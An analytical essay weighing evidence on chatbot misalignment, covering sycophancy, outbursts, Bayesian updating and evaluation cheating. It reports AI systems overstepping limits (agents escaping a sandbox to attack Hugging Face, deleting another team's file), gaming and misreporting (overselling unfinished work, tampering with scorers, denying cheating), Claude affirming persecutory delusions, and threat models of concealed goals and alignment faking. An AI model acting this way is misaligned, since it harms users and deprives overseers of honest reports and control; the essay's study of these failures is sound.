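Anthropic has measured something closer to the harm that flattery can do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call these forms of disempowerment.

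Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Typically, the user was already suspicious and kept asking for confirmation, which Claude gave. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users appeared to regret something they had done, such as sending a message Claude had written for them. The true figures are probably higher, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice will not return to say so.

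Harm rates differ widely between subjects, which an average doesn't show. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the total. A company could therefore lower its average by attracting more programmers, without improving its model. Suppose that 10% of conversations are about relationships and have a rate of 8%, while the rest have a rate of 0.5%. The average is 1.25%. If the share of relationship conversations falls to 5%, the average drops to about 0.9%, even though the rate in those conversations is still 8%.

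The judge's ratings in this study call for some caution because Sharma and colleagues compared them with a person's on only 50 conversations. The two gave the same rating 74% of the time and were within one step of each other on a four-step scale 96% of the time. That agreement is reasonable for a broad picture, but 50 conversations are too few to show whether the judge wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, which would be enough to account for the 0.076%. A first filter passed only about 7% of conversations to the main judge, which should have removed many false alarms. The researchers also warn against treating the figures as precise.

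They also found that about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis. This figure describes the people who talk to Claude and doesn't measure how well Claude treated them. A perfect chatbot might even have a higher figure, because people in trouble would trust it more.

OpenAI's 2025 estimates are also mostly of this type. In a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% (the groups overlap) show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, each group would contain about 1.2 million people. These estimates indicate how many people could be affected if ChatGPT handles such conversations badly, but they don't measure how often it does.

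The two quantities combine by multiplication:

harm rate = share of messages from people in crisis × failure rate on those messages

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If ChatGPT answered one in 20 of them badly, this would add only 2.5 bad replies per 100,000 messages to the overall harm rate. That contribution would look very low, but a person who sent 20 such messages would probably get at least one bad reply.

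OpenAI published only relative changes in the failure rate. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in real use by 65% in conversations about suicide and severe mental illness, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 14% or from 1% to 0.35%.

The missing rate probably cannot be calculated from the later figures for GPT-5.4, because the figures required concern different models and months and use different definitions. Dividing 3.7 unsafe replies about self-harm by 50 messages with suicidal signs, both per 100,000, suggests a failure rate of about 7%. But the same division for psychosis and mania gives 5.2 out of 10, and it is hard to believe that GPT-5.4 fails half of the people who show such symptoms. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing the failure rate among the conversations that it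 classifies as high-risk.

Users' ratings would not reveal the problem. In feedback from Claude's users, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The same was true of conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Ratings were low only when users regretted what they had done.

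### Sixteen bad hours in a year

Averages over time can hide as much as averages over people. Suppose a chatbot behaves perfectly all year except for 16 hours, roughly the time that xAI's faulty code was live in July 2025, and that during those hours 10% of its replies are abusive. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so if traffic is steady, the harm rate for the year is

0.10 × 16 / 8,760 ≈ 0.018%

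That is about 18 abusive replies per 100,000, less than a third of the rate at which OpenAI's judge flagged GPT-5.4 for harassment. If the chatbot writes 100 million replies a day, it sends nearly 7 million abusive ones before anyone fixes it. Another chatbot could reach the same total by sending about 18,000 a day for a year.

Both cases have the same annual rate but different consequences. Thousands of people might see the same hateful claim within an hour and repeat it to each other. If the fault affected replies to suicidal people, crisis lines might receive a surge of calls that they could have handled if spread over a year.

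A two-week measurement would be a poor guide to the rest of the year. It would probably miss the episode, because a randomly chosen fortnight has only about a 4% chance of overlapping with those 16 hours. If it contained all of them, it would show a harm rate of nearly 0.5%, about 26 times the annual figure.

### Failures with a shared cause

The formulas for rare failures treat each reply as an independent draw, like a roll of a die. This is reasonable if replies vary only through the random choice of words, but wrong when one cause, such as a faulty instruction or a bad update, affects many replies at once.

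Suppose that each day there is a 1% chance that a mistake in a chatbot's instructions makes 10% of that day's replies harmful, and that otherwise none are. The long-run harm rate is then 0.1%. A tester who checks 10,000 replies would find ten failures on average, but the chance of finding none depends heavily on how many days the checks are spread across.

| Source of the failures | Replies tested | Chance of finding none |
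|---|---|---|
| Each reply fails independently | 10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| A daily risk of faulty instructions | 10,000 on one day | 99% |
| A daily risk of faulty instructions | 100 a day for 100 days | about 37% |

Testing a million more replies on a day when the instructions are good would make no difference, because they would all run under the same instructions. The tester has made only one observation of what matters, which is whether the instructions are faulty. Testing the same number of replies across many days, or many versions of the instructions, gives much more information.

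Williams and colleagues' threshold of 0.00286% relies on independent sampling, but their data suggest that misbehaviour varies with conditions that many users share. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within a single model than between successive models. Williams and colleagues could not separate the effects of changing traffic from those of system prompt updates and other adjustments by OpenAI.

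Whether a pre-release test can find a shared cause depends on where the cause lies. GPT-4o's flattery was in the trained model, so a test before launch could have found it. The code behind Grok's July posts arrived in an update to a product already in use, so earlier tests of the model could not have included it. Some of Bing's outbursts were reactions to reports of earlier ones, and a simulation using web pages from before the launch would not have contained those reports.

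## How far the episodes should change a belief about alignment

Two chatbots can have the same low harm rate for very different reasons, and the reason matters for predicting what they will do in new situations. There are three main hypotheses about a chatbot that nearly always behaves well and occasionally writes something terrible:

- Sound values. The model reliably tries to do what its developers and users legitimately want, and its terrible replies are slips.
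- A thin character. The model usually plays a helpful assistant, but an unusual conversation, a careless instruction or a little bad training can bring out a different character.
- Concealed goals. The model has aims that conflict with what people want, and it behaves well because good behaviour currently serves those aims.

The existence of a terrible reply hardly helps to tell whether a deployed chatbot has sound values or a thin character. Suppose a model with sound values writes one such reply in 100 million, and a model with a thin character writes one in a million. After a billion replies, the chance of at least one is above 99.99% for both. In a test of 1,000 replies, the chance is about 1 in 100,000 with sound values and 1 in 1,000 with a thin character, so finding one there would be strong evidence, favouring the thin character by 100 to 1. The public episodes are closer to the billion-reply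 case, because they are the worst replies that millions of people have come across and chosen to share.

The number of unprompted failures would be more informative than the fact that some occurred. A billion replies should contain about 10 if the model has sound values and about 1,000 if its character is thin. Companies can check their own records for this difference, but outsiders rarely can.

Outsiders can sometimes judge the form, cause and persistence of a failure from a transcript. A failure by a model with sound values should usually look like a botched attempt at the task, whereas one that reveals a different character should have a consistent manner of its own. A failure is better evidence of a thin character if it was caused by something small, such as a few lines about being engaging, than if it took hours of deliberate attack. A model with sound values should also recover quickly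 when the user objects.

By these measures, Bing is good evidence of a thin character. Its hostility was coherent, sometimes needed only an ordinary request to start, and could continue for an hour against the user's wishes. Grok's July posts are weaker evidence because nobody has published how other models respond to the same instructions. The Gemini message had a consistent hostile tone, but a single message can't show that the hostility would persist.

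GPT-4o doesn't fit any of the three hypotheses well. Its flattery was too common to be a slip, and it did not come from another character displacing the assistant. Training had made the assistant itself a flatterer. This fourth possibility, a stable character with a bad habit, is easy to overlook when discussing outbursts.

### Why concealed goals predict few outbursts

An employee who is embezzling money has good reason to be polite to customers, because complaints lead managers to look closely at the employee's work. A model with concealed goals would be in a similar position. If it threatened a user, people would post screenshots and the developer would probably retrain it, which could remove the goals.

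*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes how such a model might arise. Developers have commercial reasons to train models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. Those tasks reward gathering resources and influence, so enough of this training could produce an agent with long-term goals. Most such agents would want to appear aligned during training to keep their goals until deployment. Once a model was doing this, training based only on its results would no longer shape its goals.

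Hostile outbursts are mild evidence against concealed goals. Quarrelling over what year it is would not serve any plan, so a chatbot skilled at deception would avoid it. A less skilled one might reveal its goals by accident, but more likely by writing out a scheme to avoid retraining than by calling someone a bad user.

A lack of outbursts is not evidence against concealed goals. Concealed goals are slightly less likely, though, because a model would have to hide them successfully every time. Present models make mistakes at most things they do, so a model hiding its goals would presumably make mistakes at that too, and some would be visible in its written reasoning. Hubinger says the misaligned characters researchers have found so far are easy to detect for this reason. They state their bad intentions in their reasoning, and researchers can elicit them with staged scenarios.

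He expects misalignment to become harder to detect, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests. He also thinks greater capability changes which characters training favours. A weak model does badly when it imitates a superintelligence, so training favours characters that resemble fictional AIs. A stronger model can act on its own guess about how a real superintelligence would behave, and a misaligned character of that kind could be much better at hiding.

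### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. The numbers below are invented, and the first ones don't account for concealed goals.

Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is equally likely to have a thin character or sound values. The chatbot then becomes coherently and persistently hostile, which is four times as probable if its character is thin. The odds of a thin character become 4 to 1, so the probability rises from 50% to 80%.

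The developer then releases five more models without a similar episode. Each release had a 0.95 chance of being clean if the developer's models have sound values, and a 0.7 chance if their character is thin. The odds are now

4 × (0.7 / 0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.87

This is a probability of about 46%, slightly below the starting value. The first clean release lowers the probability only from 80% to 75%, but five together more than offset the increase from the dramatic episode.

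The calculation treats the five releases as independent. If they all used the same training method and the same filters, they could all be clean for the same reason, just as a million replies can all be harmless because of one good system prompt. In the extreme case, the five would count as a single observation, and the probability of a thin character would stay at 75%.

Adding concealed goals as a hypothesis changes the results more. In the table, this hypothesis starts with a probability of 20%, and both the episode and the clean releases are assumed to be exactly as likely under it as under sound values.

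| | Sound values | Thin character | Concealed goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| After the episode | 18% | 73% | 9% |
| After five clean releases | 42% | 37% | 21% |

Sound values remain twice as probable as concealed goals throughout. On these assumptions, no number of outbursts or polite releases would change that ratio, which is the one that matters most for how far to trust a powerful system. Changing it would take other evidence, some of which Hubinger hopes will come from interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. His reason is that a more capable model may be better at faking good behavior in a test but no better at doing so without thinking about it.

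### The record since August 2025

No chatbot episode between August 2025 and early December 2026 seems to have become as notorious as the four from 2023 to 2025. Among the smaller ones were Gemini's self-insulting loops, which were still in the news in August 2025. In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and Musk blamed "adversarial prompting". Whether that episode belongs on the list is debatable, because Grok was flattering its owner rather than its users.

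Other failures became known only because companies searched their own records. ChatGPT kept denying that there had been an earthquake near the user, in a conversation very like Bing's quarrel about *Avatar* but without the insults. Claude's "CONFIRMED" replies to people who believed they were being persecuted were probably more harmful than most of what Bing wrote, but neither failure caused a public scandal.

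The period still includes many releases, with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and several later models from OpenAI alone. Ten clean and independent releases would lower the probability of a thin character in the worked example to about 16%. The real probability should fall less than that because the releases share methods and because some failures may go unseen or unreported. After July 2025 xAI began to block hate speech before Grok posted it, so a later version of Grok could be just as likely to generate it without anyone on X seeing it. Reporters may also be less interested in rude chatbots than they were in 2023.

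The most alarming incidents of 2026 involved agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents in a British safety evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online.

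The agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, so this doesn't count as a failure of a deployed chatbot in ordinary use. But nobody had asked them to do it, and breaking into another company's systems is much worse than an insult. A list of chatbot outbursts would leave the attack out and make 2026 look like a good year for alignment, which is a reason not to rely on such a list alone.

### Whether good behaviour should count as much as bad

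Karnofsky drew a fairly modest conclusion from the Bing chatbot's behaviour in 2023. His best guess was that the chatbot was "acting out a kind of story" from its training text, and he thought it less likely to have developed goals of its own. He thought more of the training that had made ChatGPT polite might easily fix the problem. He was more disturbed that nobody could explain the behaviour while companies were racing to build more powerful systems. He expected Bing to become less strange and warned that the improvement might be falsely reassuring.

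He was right about the improvement, and his warning is reasonable if a developer can remove the strange behavior without understanding it. But someone who expects outbursts to disappear whether or not the underlying problem is solved can't treat the outbursts as strong evidence of that problem.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, similarly argues that people who became more worried because of Sydney should become less worried when later models do not behave like Sydney. He thinks some of them want to learn from failures of alignment but not from successes. Probability theory supports updating in both directions. If a hypothesis makes an outburst more probable, it makes the absence of an outburst less probable, so the absence counts against it. Each uneventful release may count only a little, as the worked example shows, but there have been many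 more of them than scandals.

He argues mainly against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rated behaviour in training, and that a superintelligent AI with such drives would create a world worth nothing to people. On the book's website, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists MechaHitler, ChatGPT's sycophancy and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks among the things their theory predicts. One user reported that Claude apologised when caught and then went back to cheating in places harder to spot.

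*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* describes AIs as seeming helpful in the typical case, but with "a regular stream of spectacular mishaps". That accurately describes the record up to the summer of 2025, but a model with a thin character would produce the same pattern. MechaHitler is evidence against sound values, but it gives little reason to think the model had strange drives rather than that it slipped into playing an internet troll. Claude's cheating fits the theory of strange drives better, because a drive should reappear in ordinary work and survive a correction.

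Carlsmith's charge is only partly fair to Yudkowsky and Soares. If one bad habit can spread to others, as in emergent misalignment, good habits might spread too. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they accept this as "minor" good news and say that relatively weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected. They don't extend the good news to AIs with dangerous capabilities.

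Carlsmith also disputes the step from strange drives to disaster. A strange AI will do something odd on some inputs, but those may not be the inputs that matter, and the odd behaviour may not be an attempt to seize power. An image classifier can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still work on ordinary photographs. The four chatbot episodes fit this argument well, since all were strange and none was an attempt to gain power. The attack on Hugging Face fits it less well, because the odd behaviour was a real intrusion.

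Hubinger counts successes as evidence too. He called Bing blatantly misaligned in 2023, but in late 2025 he wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned". He had also lowered his probability that pretraining alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model, from 5–10% to 1–5%. He remains very worried about future systems because developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem, in which a person can read what a model did and tell whether it was wrong. That check will fail when models do things too complex for people to follow. In early 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from training on long real-world tasks. He still considers this the most concerning route, and he thinks developers had barely begun that kind of training. Neither Bing's failures nor the politeness of later chatbots is much evidence about the risk from such training.

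Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another alignment researcher, agrees with Hubinger about current models but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argues that models gain an understanding of human values from their training text, so developers no longer have to build it by trial and error. An aligned model can then help supervise a successor that is only slightly more capable. The two disagree mainly about whether developers will be able to see and correct future failures.

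### Whether developers learn from each failure

Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Developers can learn from MechaHitler and build the next model differently, as engineers do after a bridge falls. He does not expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models cost so much to build, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, similarly told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

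The public episodes somewhat support this argument. Unlike Bing, the finished GPT-4 did not become known for hostility, and GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

But the lessons were often narrow or slow to take effect. xAI promised tighter control over Grok's instructions in May 2025, yet Grok failed again in July. OpenAI replaced its most flattering model with one that was still too sycophantic.

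People also have to notice failures to learn from them, and mild flattery attracts much less attention than the crude flattery of April 2025 did. If developers correct only the faults they can see, the number of visible faults will fall faster than the total. Suppose a model has 80 visible faults and 20 hidden ones, and retraining removes 95% of the visible faults and none of the hidden ones. That leaves 4 visible faults and 20 hidden ones, so the total falls by only 76%.

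Retraining could also turn a visible fault into a hidden one. In *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a satire on the plan to solve problems as they arise, a scholar clubs a captive for an unwelcome thought and says, "now I've trained you not to want that". As far as anyone can tell, today's models are not plotting an escape, but a milder version of this has happened with retraining. When OpenAI retrained its misaligned GPT-4o on good health advice, the model's less visible tendency to write insecure code partly survived.

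Clean releases are weaker evidence if developers train specifically against outbursts, because even models with a thin character might then have a 0.9 chance of a clean release. In the worked example, five clean releases would then leave the probability of a thin character at about 75%, instead of 46%.

A visible failure also serves as a warning only if people agree that it was a failure of alignment. Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because some people will dismiss as a minor bug what others take as a warning. Google attributed its chatbot's failure to a looping bug, and xAI attributed its own to deprecated code. A developer who believes such an explanation will fix the bug and not investigate further.

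Finally, a failure has to be recoverable. An insult usually is, and OpenAI could restore an older model within a day. But some people died after mental health crises that developed during conversations with ChatGPT, and improving the next model could not help them. Hubinger worries about a larger-scale problem with AI systems that design their own successors. If a misaligned model could secretly make its successor pursue its goals, the developer might never get a clean second attempt, even if the model lacked the power to take over the world.

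The argument from learning is therefore strong for faults like Bing's, which were obvious and mostly did limited damage. It is much weaker for subtle flattery, and it applies to concealed goals only if people can detect them, which is in doubt. Leike himself told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models are not really superhuman yet.

### Whether people are any better

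People have outbursts too, and most people who once screamed at a colleague are not secretly malicious. A call centre worker who takes 50 calls a day, 240 days a year, will handle 480,000 calls in 40 years. A worker who was vicious to only one of those callers would have an excellent record. A chatbot that is vicious in one conversation in a million has less than half that worker's rate of vicious behaviour.

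Even Hubinger would find it a close call to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus would hold after ideal reflection and those of an average person, and he would probably pick Claude. So an outburst does not prove that a model has bad values, any more than it does for a person.

People forgive a worker's outburst because they know a lot about the usual causes. The worker may have been exhausted or grieving, or had just taken a call from someone abusive, and is probably ashamed the next day. Nobody has comparable experience with language models. Gemini had been answering homework questions when it wrote "please die" to a student, and that is not a familiar cause of an outburst. This lack of experience should also make people slower to assume the worst. A stranger who wrote those words might well be dangerous, because cruelty in people tends to go with other harmful traits, but a model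 that writes them may have no lasting disposition to cruelty.

A chatbot's failures also differ from a worker's in scale. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that makes one copy abusive will tend to do the same to all of them, whereas one worker's bad day has little to do with how the other workers behave. At 100 million conversations a day, the chatbot with a better record than the worker would still be abusive 100 times a day.

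Shared weights also have the advantage that a company can replace every copy of a faulty model at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas it can't retrain its entire staff overnight. The comparison with people is a good reason not to treat an outburst as proof of malice, but it doesn't justify treating one as harmless, because a weakness that would be tolerable in one employee can be serious in a system that millions of people use.

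### Overselling and cheating in ordinary work

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that common, undramatic failures are a better reason to doubt current models than rare, spectacular ones. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he reports that models often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He also reports that on very difficult tasks they quite commonly cheat without making clear that they have done so.

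Greenblatt describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the experiments in a research paper and try some further ideas. The model often skipped substantial parts of the work without reporting it, and was most likely to skip parts that were hard to do and hard to check. Its reports on unfinished work tended to contain long lists of accomplishments, sometimes with check marks, and could mislead other AI models he had asked to review the work. Greenblatt would call a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest", though he adds that traits that go together in people may not do so in AIs.

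Some of this could be lack of ability, since a model that loses track of a long task might sincerely report that it has finished. But when Greenblatt asked whether it had completed all the instructions, the model typically said at once that it had not. The model had the information but had written a report that gave the opposite impression, which looks more like a failure of alignment than of reliability.

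Greenblatt calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects it comes from a collection of habits that earned high scores in training, when graders could not easily tell good work from work that looked good. He does not think the models have coherent hidden goals or are sabotaging his work on purpose. GPT-4o's flattery probably had a similar origin. In both cases training rewarded approval, and the model learned to get it in ways that did not serve the user. The model behaves like this while still playing the assistant, so the problem is not a weakly established character.

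This evidence has advantages over the public outbursts because the behaviour is common enough to study without relying on a few screenshots, recurs across different tasks, and occurs without provocation. But Greenblatt is mostly describing his own experience with two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he often had them work unsupervised on tasks at the limit of their abilities. He expects people who work closely with a model on typical programming tasks to see less of this behaviour.

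Tests by other organisations suggest that the problem is not limited to Greenblatt's way of working. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). All five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Refusing to admit cheating is more worrying than the behaviour Greenblatt describes, because it comes closer to deliberate concealment.

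In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

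| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The large differences are much too big to be chance, but the small ones may not mean much, because estimates based on so few scenarios have wide 95% ranges. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8%. Even the lowest rate, about one run in 125, is roughly 13 times the rate at which OpenAI's judge flagged GPT-5.4's replies for harassment. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Gray Swan wrote its scenarios for its test, while OpenAI sampled real traffic.

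The low rates at the top of the table are what Greenblatt would have predicted. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist where even experts struggle to judge the work. Gray Swan can count only the cheating it can detect, so its figures are better evidence about the first prediction than the second.

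Greenblatt also explains how this ordinary dishonesty could eventually lead to concealed goals. Companies keep the training methods whose models look good in actual use. If training still rewards cheating, that choice favours models that cheat in training and behave well elsewhere. Schemers, which behave well in order to gain power later, are one kind of model that would do this, though not the only kind. Redwood Research notes that changes to training might reduce the risk. But if visible cheating falls, models could have become more honest or could have learned when not to cheat.
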